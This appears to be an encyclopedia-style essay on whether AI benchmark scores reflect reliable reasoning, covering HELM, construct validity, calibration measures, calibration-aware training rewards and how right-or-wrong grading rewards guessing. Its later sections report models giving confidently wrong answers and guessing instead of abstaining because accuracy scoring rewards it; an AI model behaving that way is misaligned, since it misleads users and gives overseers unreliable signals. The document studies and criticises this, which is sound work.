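# Benchmark scores as stand-ins for reliable reasoning in AI models

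## What a benchmark score measures and what it stands in for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded in a fixed way, that people use to compare models. The best-known benchmarks today test language models, which are programs that take in text and produce text. Developers quote the scores when they release a model, and buyers look at them when they choose one. Researchers often justify a new method by showing that it beats the best existing score.

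Benchmarking took its present form in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes how DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had spent years funding machine translation and computer vision research that promised a lot, with no good way to tell whether anyone was making progress. It settled on shared, narrow problems with public data for building the systems and unseen data for testing them. A classic example is MNIST, which tests whether a program can identify the handwritten digit in a small grey image. Current methods get about 99.87% right, and the meaning of that score is much less open to dispute than the meaning of a score on a benchmark said to measure reasoning.

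### From one question to one number

A benchmark score depends on a set of tasks, a prompt that presents each task to the model, a grader that decides whether the answer passes, and an average over the results. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2025) published a sample question from its HELM Long Context leaderboard that shows all four.

The task is to give the address of the pub run by Mick Carter, a character in the British soap opera *EastEnders*. The question comes after more than a thousand short documents, nearly all of them irrelevant. The model has to find and combine document 170, which names Carter as landlord of the Queen Victoria, and document 252, which gives the pub's address. The model is instructed, at both the start and end of the prompt, to give only the answer. The grader is a string match, a program that compares the text of the response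 with the answer key, "46 Albert Square, Walford, London E20". A response identical to the key scores 1, but "number 46, Albert Square, in Walford" scores 0 even though it gives the correct address.

CRFM asked each model 100 questions of this sort. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, scored 0.70. CRFM then averaged this score with the model's scores on four other tasks: 0.88 on simpler questions about passages, 0.97 on multiple-choice questions about novels, 0.174 on plot summaries and 0.214 on retrieving one of several identical requests from a long conversation. GPT-4.1 ranked first in the table with a mean of 0.588.

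These five numbers do not share a unit. The summary score measures overlap with a reference text, so 0.174 does not mean that 17% of the summaries were right. Two years earlier, *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), from the same centre, had called averaging unlike metrics "dubious semantically". It instead ranked models by mean win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. The drawback is that a model's win rate changes whenever someone adds another model to the table.

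More goes missing between the answer and the average than the units. The prompt in the Carter example forbids any words beyond the answer, so a model that was half guessing looks the same as one that had found both documents. Three qualities drop out of sight this way:

- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers: of the answers a model gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right.
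- Abstention is declining to answer, or asking for more, because the answer is unknown or the question lacks needed information (refusing a harmful request is a different matter).
- Stability is correct behaviour that persists across repeated runs and under perturbation, meaning a change to the task, such as new wording or an irrelevant sentence, that should not affect whether the model can solve it.

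On the Carter question, "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a confident wrong address. Even an accurate average can hide how consistently models answer the same question. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, gives an example. A set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two groups of tasks, word problems about small tables and judgments of whether arguments are logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on each question, and success rates varied more between questions. On the logic problems, they more often got the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, a difference that a user would notice but the average doesn't show.

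### From "82% on this test" to "fit for this job"

Suppose a vendor reports that a model scored 82% on a reasoning benchmark, and an insurance company wants a model to answer customers' questions about their policies. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a framework from psychological testing for cases like this. In it, a measurement M supports an inference I only together with a set of assumptions A. They write this as M ∧ A → I. Concluding from the score that the model can do the insurer's job takes several inferences, each with its own assumptions. The table applies the conditions they list to the insurer's case.

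| Inference | What the insurer concludes | What it has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would get about 82% on new questions of the same type | The test questions played no part in building the model; they are independent draws from one population; there are enough of them |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tests of the same ability | Performance holds up on related problems and data; the score stays informative under other metrics |
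| Conceptualisation | It has the ability on the label, here reasoning | The tasks capture what is essential to the ability; the data cover its range; the metric reflects success |
| Decision | The company should use it | The rule for deciding reflects costs and benefits; it is fair across groups of people; it has no harmful wider effects |

NIST separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the larger population of similar questions. If a model scores 82% on 100 independent questions, the standard error of that score as an estimate of generalised accuracy is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 100), or about 0.038, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 74% to 90%. With 1,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 80% to 84%. On the 100-question test, a model that scores 79% may therefore be no worse than one that scores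 82%. These calculations are valid only if the model has not already seen the questions. Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data, violates this condition, and adding more questions does not correct for it.

Extrapolating from benchmark scores has a mixed record, at least in computer vision, where researchers have studied it longest. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe an experiment in which Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure to build a new test set for ImageNet, a large benchmark for recognising objects in photographs. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Rankings seem to carry over to new data better than absolute scores do, which helps a company choose between two models but doesn't help it much in deciding whether either is good enough.

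The decision also depends on matters that no test of the model settles. Suppose that 18 answers in every 100 are wrong. If the model marks most of those 18 as doubtful, or asks the customer for the missing policy number, staff can catch them. If it gives them in the same tone as the 82 correct answers, customers will act on them. Accuracy is 82% in both cases, but the errors do more harm in the second.

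### Proxies and construct validity

A proxy is something measured in place of what one wants to know, because it is easier to measure. Accuracy at answering mathematics problems, for example, is a proxy for mathematical reasoning. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses this example to show a mismatch between what a benchmark measures and what is claimed from it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and it belongs to the conceptualisation row of the table.

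A test can fail as a proxy by leaving out part of the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call construct underrepresentation. The American school competition AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from AIME questions therefore provides little evidence about how a model handles awkward numbers. Similarly, a reasoning benchmark with no unanswerable questions underrepresents reasoning if reasoning well includes knowing when a question has no answer.

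The opposite fault is construct irrelevance, where the score depends on something other than the ability. The usual cause is format. In *HELM Lite*, GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4, and Liang and colleagues attributed this to its following instructions less well. They defended the strict scoring, reasonably, because a program that uses the output needs it in the right format. But a model may then score lower in mathematics because its answers are chatty. Irrelevant factors can raise a score as well as lower it, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this makes them hard to detect.

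*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review so far of benchmarks for language models. It started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 in the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened the abstracts and left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering the phenomenon it set out to measure, the task, the metric and its authors' claims.

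- 78.2% of the papers defined the phenomenon. Of those definitions, 47.8% were contested, with several competing meanings or no clear one.
- Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 28.5% used only tasks constructed for the purpose.
- 12.3% drew their questions exclusively from whatever datasets were easy to get.
- 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match with a key, and 40.7% did so exclusively.
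- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it measured.

Nearly every paper in the review fell short in at least one area, though the counts are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers coded each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement was only moderate (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it gave obscure and famous tests equal weight. It therefore describes how academics build benchmarks better than it describes the few scores in a typical product announcement.

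A benchmark can still be useful when its documentation is incomplete. Bean and colleagues worked through the example of GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. It is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, using short free-response questions scored by exact match. They judged it "generally valid" for performance on grade-school mathematics, though with contamination probably inflating later scores. They had reservations about readers extending the result from mathematics problems to logical reasoning in general.

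### HELM, and why the single figure survived

Researchers have reported more than accuracy since at least 2022. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the paper that launched Stanford's HELM project, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations on 16 core scenarios, each a task in a particular domain and language. They aimed to report seven metrics for every scenario: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They managed 98 of the 112 combinations. Robustness meant worst-case accuracy when a program altered the input, for instance by adding typing errors, which covers part of stability. Abstention was not a separate metric.

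Accuracy and robustness had a strong positive correlation across scenarios, but the relationship between accuracy and calibration depended on the test. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most likely continuation of a passage, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

A year later, *HELM Lite* dropped both measurements. It dropped calibration because many newer models' public interfaces no longer exposed the probabilities the models assign to their answers. It dropped the perturbations because robustness had tracked accuracy so closely that running them seemed redundant. The second reason is weaker than it seems, because a strong correlation across 30 models can hold even if one of them collapses. TNLG v2, a large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, was the third most accurate on a set of questions about stories,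 at 72.6%, but Liang and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 38.9% when they perturbed the inputs. The original accuracy score alone would not have revealed that drop to someone choosing a model. *HELM Lite* does limit its claim, saying that it holds at least for the simple perturbations the project had used.

Cost was also a factor. The original evaluation took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in fees for commercial models and some 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. A single figure costs much less to produce and gives a ranking, which a table of seven metrics does not do by itself. NIST notes that evaluators often report one accuracy figure for a whole benchmark. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, NIST acknowledges that such tests cannot meet every objective and recommends them especially to organisations short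 of time, expertise or resources, as most buyers are.

HELM's later leaderboards moved the same way. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) compares models by their mean score, and the best model with openly available weights scored 0.786. The HELM software can still measure things other than accuracy, but the project entered maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to its documentation page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.

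### The argument, premise by premise

The critics' case comes from several fields and rarely appears in one piece. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Benchmark scores count right answers under controlled conditions.
2. Production, meaning real work for real users, also needs calibration, abstention and stability.
3. Accuracy does not guarantee any of these.
4. Developers select, tune and partly train models against benchmark scores.
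5. Optimising for a score neglects, and sometimes harms, whatever the score leaves out.

Therefore a high score is weak evidence that a model will reason soundly in production.

The gap that premises 1 to 3 describe would exist even if nobody had ever tuned a model to a test. According to premises 4 and 5, the gap widens with use. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less informative once people make it a target. A critic could reject the point about optimisation and still accept much of the conclusion.

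Premise 1 roughly describes how benchmarks work, though in the review by Bean and colleagues, 13.0% of benchmarks used human raters and 17.1% used another model as judge. Whether premise 2 holds depends on the job. A pharmacist checking a dose needs calibration far more than someone who asks for forty slogans and throws away thirty-eight.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which is too weak as written to support the conclusion. A high score can be evidence of reliability without guaranteeing it, just as height is evidence that a person plays basketball well. The strength of that evidence depends on the probability that a reliable model gets a high score, divided by the probability that an unreliable one does. If unreliable models score high as often as reliable ones, the ratio is 1 and the score is no evidence of reliability. If they seldom do, the score is good evidence and the critics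 are wrong. So premise 3 has to mean that many inaccurately confident, over-eager or unstable models score well. That is an empirical claim, and it may be true for some of these qualities but not others. In HELM's 2022 data, it looks doubtful for robustness and plausible for calibration.

Fodor's *Line Goes Up?* (2025) is the fullest statement of the case. Fodor argues that developers fit models to the tests, that few benchmarks come with evidence of relevance to real tasks, and that models which score well often fail when the task changes slightly. On relevance, he cites interviews with 19 policy analysts, academics and industry professionals who had used benchmarks to make decisions about models, most of whom found it hard to connect the questions with their own work. Fodor also objects to judging a model's ability by how hard the problems it solves are for people. FrontierMath, a benchmark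 of very hard mathematics, may well demand deep insight from people, but its answers are numbers, so the grader never examines the reasoning.

That objection to grading holds for any generation of models, but the paper's evidence about what models can do will go out of date sooner. It dates from February 2025 and mostly concerns GPT-4 and its contemporaries. Fodor says models trained to reason step by step were too new for significant evaluation, and the doubts about them rest largely on theory.

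In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) instead base their argument on deployed systems. They collected 28 cases from education, healthcare, software engineering and law in which systems with good test results served people badly, and sorted the failures into three types. Proxy displacement means treating a convenient metric as a valid measure of something complex. Their examples include code generators that did well on programming tests but introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of solutions. Temporal collapse means mistaking people's performance while using a tool for lasting skill. Distributional concealment means that an average hides failure for particular groups.

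A collection of failures can show that the gap exists, but not how often good scores lead to good service. Some of the cases also fit poorly in a paper on generative AI. The Epic sepsis model, hospital software that missed 67% of sepsis cases, predicts risk from patient records and doesn't generate content. Mondal and Bhardwaj's remedy also goes beyond the three qualities. They want evaluators to measure utility, meaning the user's capability after working with the system minus the capability before. By that standard, a perfectly calibrated and stable tutor still fails if its pupils learn nothing. In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) similarly argue that static benchmarks reveal little about real-world performance and that governance needs continuing evaluation grounded in law.

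These writers do not all claim the same thing. Fodor at times comes close to saying that language models cannot reason, and describes the reasoning models of early 2025 as imitating reasoning steps from their training data. The conclusion of the numbered argument is only that a model with a high score may not reason well in production. That weaker claim can be true even of a model that solves problems no person has solved, if it also answers some easy questions wrongly with full confidence, or changes its answer when a user rephrases the question. The weaker claim is also harder to refute, because it is about how often and how predictably a model fails in ordinary use. One impressive proof is evidence against "cannot reason", but it does not measure those failures.

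## Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

HELM stopped measuring calibration in 2023. The critics' third premise looked most plausible for calibration. To measure it, an evaluator needs the model's confidence in each answer, from 0 to 1, and the grader's verdict on that answer.

Few tests yield enough answers at any one exact confidence, such as 60%, to check it separately, so evaluators sort the answers into bins, often ten of equal width. In each bin they compare the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of each bin:

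ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ the number in bin k, aₖ the accuracy in that bin and cₖ its average confidence. The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²

The confidence in answer i is qᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better on both measures.

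### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives 90% confidence each time and gets 70 right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.70 − 0.90| = 0.20. The Brier score averages (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each right answer and 0.9² = 0.81 for each wrong one, which gives 0.25. If the model had given 70% confidence each time, the ECE would have been 0 and the Brier score 0.21.

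The second set of numbers matches the model's accuracy more closely, but it is no better for finding the 30 errors because every answer still has the same confidence. Giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones is a separate ability called discrimination. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

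| Confidence given over 100 answers, 70 of them right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

An insurer would want the model that uses 90% and 40%. If the insurer's staff check only the answers marked 40%, they read 40 answers and catch 24 of the 30 errors. The other model marks every right answer 99% and every wrong answer 98%, so a customer who took its 98% at face value would be badly misled.

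If an answer has probability p of being right and the model gives confidence q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The first term is zero when q equals p, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The second term depends on how accurate the answers are and how clearly they separate into likely right and likely wrong, so a model can also improve its Brier score just by getting more questions right.

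In a recent mathematics experiment, a model's probabilities were badly calibrated but still helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried them all. Some problems had already been solved and others were misstated, which left 87. The average probability was 61.7%, but the model solved 9 of the 87, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every problem a 50% chance.

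The AUROC, however, was 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could use such ratings to decide which problems to try first, but not to predict how many the model will solve. Nine successes are weak evidence of how well the ratings rank problems. The design probably also exaggerates the model's overconfidence, because choosing problems for their high estimates tends to favor overestimates.

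### Doubt about the facts and doubt about the question

If a user asks how far Cambridge is from Boston, the answer is about three miles in Massachusetts and more than fifty in England. A model can have both distances stored but lack the information to determine which one the user wants. If 70% of the people who ask mean Massachusetts, a calibrated model would answer "three miles" with 70% confidence, or give both answers and divide its confidence between them. It could also respond with a question about which Cambridge the user means.

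An answer key normally gives credit for only one reading of an ambiguous question. A model that answers "three miles" with 99% confidence is right about the geography, but it will be marked wrong whenever whoever wrote the key had England in mind. Asking a clarifying question scores zero under either key. Even the best single confidence level, 70%, gives an expected Brier score of 0.21 on questions like this, and learning more geography would not lower it.

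*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes epistemic uncertainty, or doubt about the facts, as a lack of knowledge that more training data or better retrieval could reduce. More data may also help a model guess what people usually mean by a question, but only the person asking can settle what they mean this time. The user can't tell from a 70% confidence score alone whether to look something up or rephrase the question.

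Calibration tests deal almost entirely with doubt about facts and calculations. The best-known source of public calibration figures is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions built by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' leaderboard page, *Humanity's Last Exam*, describes the questions as "precise and unambiguous". For *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 questions that no model could be expected to answer, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026, but the meaning of those questions is still clear.

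Tests of the other kind of doubt seldom ask for a probability. ffrench-Constant and colleagues mention MAQA, a set of questions with several valid answers, on which methods of estimating uncertainty can do worse. HiL-Bench, on Scale Labs' site, tests whether AI agents notice gaps in their instructions and ask about them. Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 has the top score, 79.67, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has 65.32. These scores measure behaviour, so a model could do well on the test and still give inaccurate estimates of its confidence in its answers.

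The two doubts are hard to separate for two of the conjectures in the mathematics experiment. The researchers' wording left out conditions that the original authors intended, which in one case allowed a value of zero that made an equation trivial. The model solved both problems as written. Khaitan and colleagues reasonably excluded them from the main count. It is hard to say whether the model's stated probabilities for them were too high, because that depends on whether those probabilities were about the problems as written or as intended.

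### Where the confidence figure comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of that exact wording, so two phrasings of the same address split the probability between them. Another problem is that models that reason before answering have usually settled on an answer before they write it down, so the final tokens look nearly certain even when the reasoning was shaky. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason answer-token probabilities did poorly in their tests, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.36.

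Most evaluators now ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage instead. This works with any model, even if its developer keeps the token probabilities private. But the percentage is generated text, and the prompt affects it. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K. The model was underconfident, with 97% accuracy and 84% average confidence. When they also asked o3 to explain its confidence score, it gave no explanation, but its calibration error fell from 24 points to 9 while its accuracy stayed the same.

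A model's stated confidence can also depend on when the evaluator asks for it. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence before and after a model attempts a problem. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, confidence generally fell after the attempt, as it should. On logic problems, though, Claude became substantially less calibrated after the extra reasoning.

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the most common answer comes up. This exposes guesses that vary from run to run, but misses mistakes that the model makes every time. It also takes much more computing. Han and colleagues put the amount at 100 times as much on hard reasoning questions, and did not use the method.

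Methods of measuring a model's confidence can disagree because they measure different things: how likely a wording is, what number the model has learned to write, and how repeatable the answer is. The model's internal state may hold better information than any of these. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tests a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's internal state, in a model that forecasts events. The probe and the model's stated probabilities ranked answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Forecasts to which the model assigned a probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

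### Whether confidence survives rewording

A user cannot rely on a confidence figure that changes whenever someone rephrases the prompt. In *Calibration Is Not Enough* (January 2026), Xia, Ulmer and colleagues tested 10 ways of estimating confidence on 11 models, using 1,000 questions from each of four sets of factual questions. They kept each question fixed and varied the instruction around it in ten ways, for example changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Counting only cases in which the answer kept its meaning, they took the standard deviation of the confidence across wordings and subtracted the average from 1, so a higher score means steadier confidence.

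By this measure, the confidence estimates are very stable when the instruction changes. Stated percentages scored 0.99 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.98 on PopQA, another question set. On PopQA, however, the same percentages had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.61, so the models were consistently and badly overconfident. The changes to the instruction were also mild, and the estimates might not hold when the question itself changes.

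Xia and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence changes when its answer does. They sampled ten answers to each question and found that confidence barely differed between answers with different meanings. On a scale where a perfect estimator scores 1, stated percentages scored 0.03 on SciQ and 0.07 on PopQA, and no method scored above 0.25 on either. If a model answers "Paris" on one run and "Lyon" on the next, with 90% confidence both times, at least one of those percentages is badly off.

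ECE and AUROC can miss this fault. In a simulation, the same researchers built an estimator that used only the difficulty of each question and ignored the answer. It got an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Such an estimator can help a company decide which questions to send to a person, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. The study did not cover agreement between samples, because its measures depend on comparing several samples.

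### Training on right-or-wrong rewards

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a program assigns a reward to the result, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Usually a right answer gets 1 and anything else gets 0. The reward is therefore the same for a lucky guess and a sound derivation, and a model that admits it doesn't know gets 0, just as it would for a confident error. The reward also doesn't depend on how confident the model says it is, so the training doesn't correct misplaced confidence.

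One possible remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Damani and colleagues instead had the model give a confidence q with each answer, and added a Brier term to the reward:

R = y − (q − y)²

As before, y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, which makes the expected reward p². Because p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

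Changing the scoring can easily remove that last property. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, also removes the property. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, marked 50%, would then earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong and marked 0%.

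The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without all the evidence. They graded answers by exact match and later tested the models on six other question sets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

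| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was 63% accurate. Its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 37 points and separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, as one would expect from a model that claimed 100% confidence every time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell during training, but only because accuracy rose towards a confidence that was already too high. Calibration got worse on the six other tests, where accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

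Adding the Brier term to the reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one point and removed nearly all of the calibration error. In a parallel experiment on mathematics, the model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.10, against 0.26 for the conventionally trained model, with almost equal accuracy. Part of the gain came from having the model analyze its own uncertainty in writing before giving a confidence number, but the reward mattered much more. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 without any analysis.

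This is good evidence that the usual reward, rather than something inherent in language models, causes much of the overconfidence. The evidence that developers have a full remedy is weaker. The retrained model still had a large ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right. Damani and colleagues also used a model far smaller than those the leading companies sell.

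### Calibration figures for the models of 2026

HLE has recorded calibration since its launch. The leaderboard reports root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. At launch, models typically had less than 10% accuracy and an error above 80 points. In August 2025, the top model in Scale AI's table had 25.3% accuracy and an error of 50 points. On the current leaderboard, updated to September 2026, the most accurate model with a calibration figure has 54.8% accuracy and an error of 39 points.

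The error has therefore fallen by about half, but part of that drop would have happened even if models had reported confidence in the same way. A model that reports 94% confidence in every answer has an error of 86 points if it gets 8% right, and 39 points if it gets 55% right. Lowering confidence in every answer also reduces the error on a hard test, even if the model can't tell which answers are wrong. In 2025, o3 had an error of 34 on HLE, compared with 83 for its predecessor, o1. When Han and colleagues replaced o3's confidence percentages with random numbers, the error was 36.

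HLE probably makes models look worse than they are in ordinary use, because its makers accepted questions only if several leading models had failed them. A model that is well calibrated on a typical mix of questions will be overconfident on a set chosen that way. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found overconfidence on average, with more on hard tasks and some underconfidence on the easiest ones.

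Calibration varies widely between models on easier tests from 2026. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models the 200 private multiple-choice questions in ConfidenceBench, three times each. Guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence would earn a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best, both at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the study, came last at 0.367. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its tie with Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimals makes this weak evidence that accuracy and calibration differ. The five models that did worse than random guessing with 25% confidence are better evidence,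 since several of them were reasonably accurate.

Later models show the same pattern. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) found that all eight models it covered were overconfident on average on MMMU-Pro, a test that combines text and images. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 59.6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), 0.108. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by AI agents. In that audit, GPT-5.6 Sol gave about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence ratings were between 90% and 100%, so they gave users little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean documents and mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find.

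The best models of 2026 are much better calibrated than those of early 2025, but many widely used models are still far too confident. A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's HLE leaderboard figures from May 2026, in which two models have nearly the same accuracy, 46.50% and 46.44%, but calibration errors of 20 and 51 points. The model with the larger error, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, is also one of the two that did best on ConfidenceBench, so good calibration on one test does not guarantee good calibration on another. Buyers cannot make this comparison for some newer models. Scale Labs, for example, lists an accuracy of 46.12% for Sonnet 5.5 but no calibration error.

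## Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even a perfectly calibrated model can raise its score on most benchmarks by answering questions it will probably get wrong. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average, which is more than abstaining earns whenever p is above zero. On a four-option multiple-choice question, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average.

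An evaluator can change this by subtracting points for errors. Let t be the chance of being right above which the evaluator wants an answer. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score of an answer with probability p of being right is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, for example, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. An answer with a 0.6 chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better to abstain. An answer with a 0.8 chance has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model does better to answer. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading. An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong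 one.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. One guesses on the other 40 and gets a quarter of them right, finishing with 70 right and 30 wrong. The other abstains on all 40. The guesser has higher accuracy, 70% to 60%, but with a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer it scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the abstainer still scores 60. The abstainer ranks higher once the penalty exceeds one third of a point, which corresponds to t = 0.25, the chance that each guess is right.

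OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar, real pair. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the older o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but made almost three times as many errors. The table adds the score each model would get with penalties.

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
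|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser (invented) | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 | −20 |
| Abstainer (invented) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini's lead in accuracy over GPT-5-mini seems to come from guessing rather than knowledge. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 article in *Nature*, reports a rerun in which o4-mini got 20.6% right and GPT-5-mini got 16.0%. When the prompt told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% and o4-mini got 20.2%.

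### The case for rescoring the main benchmarks

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the paper behind OpenAI's summary, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the fullest argument that grading keeps models guessing. They define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

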